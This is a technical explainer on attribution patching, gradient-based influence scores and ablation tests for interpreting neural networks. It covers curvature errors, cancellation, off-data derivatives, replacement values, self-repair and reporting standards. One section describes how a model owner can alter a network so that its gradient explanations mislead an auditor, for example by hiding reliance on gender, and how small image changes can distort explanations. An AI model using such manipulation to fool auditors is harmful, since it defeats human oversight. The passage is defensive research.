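Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing a unit's activation by multiplying the derivative from the definition of influence by the size of the change. Its errors are therefore evidence about how far derivatives can be trusted for changes of realistic size.

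In the two-unit network, input C gives hidden values (2, 4) and output −2. Suppose we replace z₂ with its value on input A, which is 0. The derivative with respect to z₂ is −2 and z₂ changes by −4, so the estimated effect is 8. The output actually rises from −2 to 6, so the estimate is exact. It is also exact for z₁, because the output, 3z₁ − z₁z₂, is linear in each unit when the other is fixed.

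The estimates become inexact if the quantity of interest is the probability of "cat". With a logit of 0 for "dog", replacing z₁ raises this probability from 0.119 to 0.269, a change of 0.150, but the derivative gives an estimate of 0.105. The sigmoid becomes steeper as the probability approaches ½, so the slope at the starting point underestimates the change.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

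Kramár and colleagues looked for units that have a large effect but receive a small estimate. They focused on these misses because finding one may require patching every unit, whereas an analyst can easily catch overestimates by patching the top-ranked units. They identified two main causes of the misses.

One case is saturated attention. With two positions to choose from, the weight on the first is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Suppose replacing a key, one of the vectors that determine the scores, changes this difference from 6 on the original prompt to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002. But the derivative at 6 is only 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change of −12 predicts a fall of 0.03, over 30 times too small. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the new vector and using derivatives only for the part of the model after the attention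 weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. For example, a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 give a total of 1. If the derivative overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundred times too small. To disrupt such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This method, GradDrop, greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so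 any cancellation must have been between its indirect effects.

The cancellation depends on the particular pair of prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs. Saturated attention, however, can persist across a whole set of prompts, and recomputing the softmax remained useful. To estimate a neuron's average effect over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching. Their experiments used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested how well the estimates rank units, but not whether the sizes of the estimates are right.

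### Errors from curvature

Zhang and Wang later analysed the sizes. Let δ be the change in a component's activation, which may be a single number or a vector, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to that activation. Taylor's theorem gives

actual effect = ∇g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, and the second-order term it drops can be large. In an example from Edin and colleagues, Q = 4X and K = 5X, so the output is QK = 20X². At X = 3, the output is 180 and its derivative is 120. Setting X to zero changes the output by −180, but attribution patching estimates a change of 120 × (−3) = −360. The second derivative is 40, so adding the second-order term, ½ × 40 × 9 = 180, gives the correct change of −180.

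The sign of the correction depends on the curvature, not on the direction of the change, because reversing δ leaves δᵀHδ the same. If a unit rises on half the prompts and falls by the same amount on the other half, the first-order estimates can cancel while the curvature errors add up. Using a large sample of prompts does not prevent this.

The relevant curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network, after the unit, so one cannot calculate it from the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the second derivative of the model's output was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

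It takes one more backward pass per component to compute the term ½ δᵀHδ, by differentiating ∇g · δ again. For large changes, this correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then divide the change into K equal steps and apply the correction at each, which reduces their bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². They measured the error on the five components with the largest actual effects, as a percentage of the range of all the actual effects:

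| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In the indirect-object task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". Across all 14 combinations of model and task, plain attribution patching had an error of between 7% and 69%. In Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction doubled the error.

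The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Averaging the gradient over ten points on the path from the old activation to the new one did not help much either, and left an error of 41% on Gemma-2-2B. As described earlier, this average times the change must equal the actual effect if there are enough points. So either the output changes too abruptly for ten points to capture, or the estimate and the measurement refer to slightly different interventions. A second-order correction at one point is unlikely to be enough in either case.

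Zhang and Wang also use the same term as a warning, dividing its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the omitted curvature could change the estimate's magnitude or sign. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by actual effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

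The score worked less well as a general detector. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. The threshold flagged 40% of all components, so it still narrows down which ones to correct.

Someone who plans to steer a model by adding to a unit's activation can test whether half the addition produces about half the effect. If it does not, the influence is unreliable for the full addition. In the Taylor formula, doubling the addition doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the leading error, so the relative error doubles.

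### Errors that remain after averaging over prompts

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested whether averaging removes errors. They estimated the effects of all the attention heads in two Qwen models on three tasks, averaged each head's estimate over 100 groups of prompts, and compared it with the head's average actual effect. Most of the remaining error had the same sign. Summed across heads, the net error was 81% to 96% of the total absolute error, whereas errors equally likely to be positive or negative would largely have cancelled.

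A recurring error can be estimated and removed. The researchers measured 1,600 exact effects on 50 other groups of prompts, calculated each measured head's average error and added it to that head's averaged estimate. On factual questions, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%, even though the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads and the rest kept their uncorrected averages. In all six combinations of model and task, using the exact measurements directly as the average effects gave 5.8 to 14.9 times the error of the corrected estimates.

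The method can also increase the error, as it did by 52% in one of the two models on the indirect-object task. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. The researchers had chosen which effects to measure by the size of the estimates, and a head's error on prompts where its estimate is large may not be typical. The measurements also take compute, so where the correction helped, it was worthwhile only for analyses of roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts or more. For smaller analyses, it was better to patch the top-ranked heads directly.

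On individual prompts, a simpler version measured 64 randomly chosen neurons in a layer and added their median error to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. Another 192 measurements replaced the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to replace the largest estimates. Taking the median error from neurons with large estimates instead usually gave worse results than no shift, because those neurons are not representative.

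Plain attribution patching was already accurate for most neurons. In three layers of Gemma-2-9B, the total error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. The much larger errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies* are compatible with this because they mostly concern attention heads and count only the five most important components. Replacing a single neuron is usually a small change to the model, smaller than replacing a whole head's output. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect derivatives to work better for small components than for whole layers.

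Accuracy can also differ greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 (not statistically significant) in π0.5. A high correlation in one model is therefore a poor reason to skip the comparison in another.

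### Derivatives off the data

A derivative may be perfectly accurate for small changes and still depend on situations that never arise. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, so z₁ = z₂ on every input. Consider two possible upper parts of the network:

g₁(z) = z₁ − z₂ and g₂(z) = 0

Both output 0 on every input, so no test on real data could distinguish them. But the influences of z₁ and z₂ are 1 and −1 in the first and 0 and 0 in the second. More generally, adding c(z₁ − z₂) to the output of any network with these two units leaves its outputs on real inputs unchanged for any number c, but raises the influence of z₁ by c and lowers that of z₂ by c.

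Leino and colleagues defend distributional marginality by arguing that it makes the measure depend only on the network's behaviour within the region where the data lie. If "behaviour" means the outputs, this example refutes the claim, because the outputs agree throughout that region but the influences differ. The example does not violate the axiom itself, which requires equal scores only when the derivatives agree on the data, and here they differ.

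The definition of the derivative shows where the outside information enters. At a data point (a, a), the derivative with respect to z₁ is the limit of

[g(a + ε, a) − g(a, a)]/ε

as ε approaches zero. The point (a + ε, a) never occurs for any ε other than zero. Distributional marginality excludes behaviour at a distance from the data but not behaviour immediately beside them, and training on the data does not determine the latter either.

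The data determine the derivative only in directions along which they vary. When both units in the example move together, the output's rate of change is the sum of their influences, which is 0 for both networks. This problem is probably common inside networks. If a layer of 400 neurons computes its values from only 100 numbers, its hidden states can vary in at most 100 independent directions at any point. Most changes to individual neurons would then produce a state that no input can produce.

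One remedy is to project the gradient onto the directions along which the data vary. Here the data lie on the line through (1, 1), and projecting (1, −1) onto that line gives (0, 0), the same as for g₂. However, the projected score no longer measures the influence of single units. If the output is 2z₂, the gradient is (0, 2) and its projection is (1, 1), so z₁ gets half the credit even though the network does not use it. In a real layer, the analyst also has to decide which directions to project onto.

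An engineer who intends to change z₁ alone needs the ordinary derivative, because that intervention moves the network into a state that no input produces. An auditor who wants to describe how the model treats real inputs should score groups of units that vary together, or use the projected gradient. Ablation has the same problem as the derivative, since setting z₁ to zero while z₂ keeps its value also creates such a state.

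### Altered images and altered networks

This freedom makes deliberate deception possible. Christopher Anders and others showed in 2020 that someone with access to a model can make its gradient-based explanations show almost anything while hardly changing its outputs on real data. A lender could, for instance, hide a model's reliance on gender from an auditor who looks only at gradients. As a defence, Anders and his colleagues proposed projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary.

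Their work concerned scores for inputs, but the argument also applies to hidden units whenever the hidden states leave some directions unused. The term c(z₁ − z₂) adds the same amount to the derivative on every input, so averaging does not reduce it, however many inputs are used.

An earlier attack, published by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and others in 2019, changed the image instead of the network. They found small changes that barely affected the image's appearance or the network's output but drastically altered the explanation, and they attributed this to the strong curvature of the network's output. Averaging gives some protection, because changing one image in a thousand can shift the class average much only if the derivatives for that image become very large. An attacker who could alter most of the images might still shift the average.

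These studies show that someone can deliberately build a network whose gradients mislead. They do not establish how often ordinary training produces such a network. An auditor who receives a model from a party with something to hide should still not rely on gradients alone.

### Impossibility results and randomisation tests

The 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and others limits what we can infer about a model's response to changes from complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients and conductance. It does not apply to an average derivative, because that measure is not complete. For the function 5x, the influence is 5 however much the output changes from a baseline.

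Although the plain average escapes the theorem, it can still misstate the effect of a finite change. The functions z² and −z² both have derivative 0 at z = 0, but raising z from 0 to 1 increases the first by 1 and decreases the second by 1. No score based only on the derivative at 0 can distinguish them. Averaging over a population of inputs helps only if the two functions have different average derivatives over that population.

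Randomisation tests instead check whether a score depends on what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and others introduced them in 2018 for saliency maps. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checks whether the map changes. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, which modifies the backward pass to produce cleaner pictures, failed because it gave much the same map with random weights. That failure does not apply to averaged hidden-unit gradients, which use the ordinary backward pass.

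The test needs some adjustment at a hidden layer because the weights above and below the cut have different roles. Randomising the weights above the cut changes g, so the ranking of units should change too. If the ranking hardly changes, it probably reflects something other than the derivative. This is a real risk for scores that include the activation or its standard deviation, since neither depends on the weights above the cut.

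Randomising only the weights below the cut may leave the influence scores unchanged. In the last hidden layer, a unit's influence on a logit is just its outgoing weight, so it would be the same even if every earlier layer were random. The measure would still describe how the output responds to the unit, but the unit would no longer detect what it did before, and a label such as "roof detector" would be wrong. Anyone who attaches a meaning to a unit therefore has to check separately what activates it.

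Adebayo and others also retrained networks on randomly assigned labels and compared the maps. This version of the test does not transfer well to hidden units. Both networks have the same input pixels, but unit 212 of the retrained network need not correspond to unit 212 of the original, so a difference between their scores would mean little.

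## Testing a ranking by changing the network

An influence ranking is computed from derivatives, so the natural way to test it is to change the units and measure what happens to the output. Leino and colleagues did this on VGG16 by setting units to zero in order of influence. The outcome depends on the inputs used, the value that replaces each activation, and the other rankings used for comparison.

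### The procedure

1. Divide the inputs at random into a ranking set and a test set. Set aside a third group for tuning if any setting, such as the number of units to remove, is still open.
2. Compute the influences on the ranking set and order the units from most positive to most negative.
3. On the test set, add a small amount to one unit at a time and compare the average change in the output with the influence times that amount.
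4. Replace the activations of the top 1% of units, then the top 2%, 5% and so on up to the whole layer, and record the quantity of interest each time.
5. Repeat step 4 from the negative end of the ranking.
6. Repeat it again with many random orders, with the units ordered by average activation, and with the units ordered by gradient times activation.
7. Plot all the curves together.

Step 3 is the only direct test of an influence. In the two-unit network, adding 0.1 to z₁ changes the output by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 on inputs A, B and C, an average of 0.1, as expected from an influence of 1. This step mainly catches programming errors, such as using a gradient from the wrong layer, and averages that do not hold on new inputs. The remaining steps check whether the ranking also predicts the effects of large changes, which the definition does not guarantee.

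Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, run a similar test on language models. They score units on 1,000 examples of a task, set the selected units to zero on 200 other examples, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing a random set of the same size and mix of component types.

Small test sets can be misleading. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared two ways of choosing the components that a language model needs for a prediction. On 28 predictions, the first method preserved the model's answer 54% of the time and the second 32%. On 150 predictions, the order reversed: the first preserved it 60% of the time and the second 65%. The 95% margin of error on each percentage is about 19 percentage points with 28 predictions and 8 with 150.

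### Zero, mean and resampled values

An analyst removes a unit by replacing its value with another. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the unit's average over a reference set. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input, drawn at random or chosen because it lacks the feature in question.

The table shows how far the output of the two-unit network falls under zero and mean ablation. A negative drop is a rise.

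| Change | Drop on A | Drop on B | Drop on C | Mean drop | Mean absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ set to 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| z₂ set to 0 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −3.33 | 3.33 |
| z₁ set to its mean, 4/3 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| z₂ set to its mean, 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −0.67 | 2 |

Zero ablation gives the same signs and the same top-ranked unit as the influences, 1 and −4/3, but a much larger gap between z₂ and the other unit. Because the output is linear in each unit, the mean drops equal the averages of gradient times activation found earlier.

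Under mean ablation, the mean drop for z₁ changes sign and the two units tie. The mean drop here equals the covariance of the derivative and the activation, which is −0.67 for both units. Such an average can be zero even for a unit that matters, so an analyst who uses mean ablation should look at absolute drops or at accuracy. Resampling from A, B and C with equal probability gives the same average drops as mean ablation in this network, though a single random replacement can give a very different drop.

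Zero ablation assumes that zero means "absent", which is reasonable for a ReLU neuron but not for an entry of the residual stream. Mean ablation assumes that the average is a neutral value, but a unit that is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest never takes its average value of 5. Resampling inserts the unit's value from another input, so the unit really does take that value, but it may not fit the other units' values on the current input. Resampling also assumes that the other input lacks whatever the unit detects.

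*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zero ablation removes both a component's typical output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study used zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests. It treats a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the heads only in the sense that switching them off completely harms it.

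For removing a few important components, recent comparisons mostly find that the choice matters little:

- Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation for attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For neurons, it was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the scoring method.
- *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%.
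- In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same group of components in GPT-2 small ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping values between prompts, though the sizes of the effects differed.

The choice matters much more when the analyst keeps the selected components and replaces all the others. Oskin ran both tests on the same components of a small language model:

| Replacement | Answer changes when the components are removed | Answer survives when only the components are kept |
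|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model adds at a token lowers the logit of the word it finally predicts. Keeping only the chosen components and setting everything else to zero removes these negative contributions, so the word's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that the chosen components produce the answer by themselves.

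A ranking can also do better with one choice of replacement values than another. Arora and colleagues found that gradient-based methods that worked well with values from a contrasting prompt did much worse with zeros. This is expected if the scores are calculated using the change to the contrasting prompt's values, because replacing the values with zeros makes a different change.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats all these replacements as doses on a single scale. In its experiments, a dose of 1 leaves a neuron at its value on a true statement, −1 gives it the value from the matching false statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. The doses that zero and mean ablation correspond to vary from prompt to prompt. Similarly, setting z₂ to zero in the two-unit network changes the unit's value by 0 on input A and by 4 on input C. It therefore helps to move a unit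 towards its replacement value in several steps and plot the output at each one.

### Choosing the comparisons

Removing any large set of units damages a network, so a drop in performance means little by itself. At a minimum, it should be compared with the drop from removing random sets of units, but this test can be too easy to pass. If most units in a ReLU layer are off on a typical image, setting random ones to zero hardly changes anything. The random sets should therefore have activations of similar size to those of the chosen units.

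Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, use a stricter control. They replace the output of a whole block with its mean, then run the network again with the same changes shuffled among the block's channels. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, replacing a block's output lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change. An ordinary ablation would have attributed the accuracy loss in MambaVision to the removal of what the blocks computed, when any change of that size would have caused it.

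This control does not work for a single neuron, which has only one value to change. For a set of neurons, the analyst can apply the same list of changes to other neurons in the layer, but some of those neurons will then take values they never have on real inputs.

Comparing a ranking with one made for a different class or task is also useful. Li and Subramani selected attention heads and feed-forward blocks for each of six tasks, using gradients averaged along a path and multiplied by the change in activation. Removing a task's own components lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than removing those selected for other tasks. When they selected individual neurons instead, the difference was 29.4 points. Removing the selected heads and blocks usually did more harm than removing random ones, so they clearly mattered, but they did so for almost every task.

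A median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for a prompt were also selected on at least half of the task's prompts, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. An average over a task can thus miss most of the neurons that score highly on a particular prompt. By contrast, Leino and colleagues found only a small gap between class and individual rankings in VGG16, and the differing results are a reason to repeat their comparison for every new model.

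### Compensation by later layers

Suppose the output is max(z₁, z₂), with z₁ = 5 and z₂ = 4. Removing z₁ lowers the output only from 5 to 4, because z₂ is then the maximum. Removing z₂ alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 5. Single ablations therefore make the two units seem to matter far less than they do together.

In language models, researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes two mechanisms that hide a component's effect. In one, a later component subtracts what the earlier one wrote, so the output is zero whether or not the earlier one is present. In the other, the later component is inactive until the earlier one fails, then supplies the missing value.

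Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair often comes from components that were already opposing the weakened one. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. As the researchers weakened the signal in these neurons, the contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 moved opposite to the signal. Lines fitted at three levels of weakening predicted the results at intermediate levels fairly well. If a component had switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. The researchers chose the directions because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for a model's other units.

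A unit's derivative accounts for opposition that grows in proportion to the unit's value, but not for a backup that only a large change would activate. If a unit adds z to the output and a later unit subtracts 0.4z, the derivative is 0.6. At z = 10, this correctly predicts that removing the unit will lower the output by 6. In the max example, z₁ has a derivative of 1, which predicts a drop of 5 when the actual drop is 1, and z₂ has a derivative of 0, the same as a unit the network never uses.

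*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that scores computed separately for each unit in the intact network can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant units. It proposes removing the top-ranked set and then checking which other units have become more important. In the max example, removing z₁ raises the effect of removing z₂ from 0 to 4, while the effect of removing an unused unit stays at 0. On a task where GPT-2 small must name the right person in a sentence, this method recovered backup heads that earlier researchers had documented.

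Removing groups of units together is also useful. When Kousar and Zia removed all the MambaVision blocks of one type, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks jointly computed.

### Keeping only the units for one class

Leino and colleagues also tested influence with the keep-only experiment mentioned earlier, in which they tried to recognise a class from a few units of VGG16's first fully connected layer. For each class, they took the network's output for that class as the quantity of interest and the images of that class as the distribution. They kept the α units with the most positive influence and the β units with the most negative influence, set the rest to zero, and left the weights unchanged. They used the reduced network,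 which they call an expert, as a binary detector, counting the class as detected when it had the highest output.

They tried many values of α and β and reported those with the best recall, the share of the class's images that the detector finds. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation on the class.

| Class | Recall of whole network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
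|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision, the share of yes answers that were correct, was 1.0 in every case. Experts with about 1% of the units, chosen by influence, could match the whole network. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the units to do so, and those with about 1% found no images.

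The published grid for one randomly selected class shows how the F1 score depends on the number of units. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The whole layer scored 0.69. With positive units only, the score was 0.39 for 8 units, 0.84 for 32 and 0.66 for 128, so adding units can make the detector worse. The highest score, 0.94, came from 512 positive and 512 negative units, but it is a poor guide to the scores in neighbouring cells.

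The comparison with the whole network is weaker evidence than it appears. The grid has 156 combinations of α and β, and the best of that many results tends to be partly lucky. Leino and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of images for the final measurement. Zeroing most of the layer also removes units that support rival classes, which can raise recall even if the kept units have no special role in recognizing the class. Choosing units by activation also improved recall in all five classes, so some of the gain probably comes from the masking and the search.

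The comparison with activation is more convincing, since those experts also benefited from a search for the best recall. But activation is an easy baseline to beat, because in a ReLU layer it doesn't distinguish units that support the class from units that oppose it. Leino and colleagues report no random control. A good one would keep the same numbers of positive and negative units but pick them at random, which would show whether the size of the influence matters as well as its sign. Repeating the experiment with mean values in place of zeros would also help, because Oskin's keep-only results depended heavily on that choice.

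### Reducing a classifier's bias

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues used influence scores to correct a model. They studied classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1, that predict one label more often than it occurs. They measured bias as the average of the predicted label minus the true label. If half of all photographs have label 1 and the classifier gives it to 58%, the bias is 8 percentage points.

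One cause is a large number of weakly predictive features, which gradient descent tends to overweight when data is limited. If more of these features favour one label than the other, their errors add up and skew predictions towards that label.

The remedy reuses the idea of a class expert. The researchers cut the network before its last layer, where each feature's influence is its weight. They kept the α features with the most positive weights and the β features with the most negative weights, and set the other weights to zero. They then searched for the α and β that minimised the bias without increasing the number of errors on the training data.

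They tested this on two versions of VGG16, one that predicted whether people had labelled a face in the CelebA collection "attractive" and one that distinguished birds from frogs. They also tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, using eight datasets with 20 training runs each. The table shows results, in percent, for both networks and three of the linear cases.

| Data | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
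|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Birds and frogs | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Synthetic | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

(The paper's text gives the first accuracy for Prostate as 57.7.) The method had large effects on CelebA and Prostate but almost none on Colon or the synthetic data. On the synthetic data, an ordinary penalty on large weights reduced the bias to 5.7 but also lowered accuracy. A simpler use of influence, removing features until equal numbers favoured each label, left the CelebA bias unchanged.

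The study is good evidence that using these scores can change a model measurably without making it less accurate. It is weaker evidence for averaging gradients, because at the last layer the method amounts to deleting small weights, and the size of a weight also depends on the scale of its feature. The study has no comparison with deleting random features or with shifting the classifier's threshold, which can also make the classifier predict each label at the right rate.

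### What to report

Others can check an influence ranking only if the report specifies every choice that could change the ranking. The right-hand column gives an example for an image classifier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights, in evaluation mode |
| Layer and units | First fully connected layer, after the ReLU, 4,096 neurons, no rescaling |
| Quantity of interest | "Cat" logit minus "dog" logit |
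| Distribution of interest | 1,000 random training images that people labelled "cat" or "dog", half of each |
| Score | Average signed derivative, not multiplied by the activation |
| Spread | Standard error, standard deviation and mean absolute derivative for each unit |
| Test inputs | 500 other images, with none from the ranking set |
| Intervention | Units set to zero together, then again to their means over the ranking set |
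| Comparisons | 100 random sets with similar activations, plus rankings by activation, by gradient times activation and for another class |
| Settings tried | Every number of units tested, and the images used to choose among them |
| Results | The full curve for each ranking, including cases where random units did as well |

For convolutional layers, the report should also give the rule for combining positions. For language models, it should give the token positions at which the analyst changed the unit and read the output. If the scores use a baseline or added noise, the report should state the baseline and number of steps, or the noise level. Publishing all the units' scores and the list of inputs lets others recompute the ranking and try other interventions.
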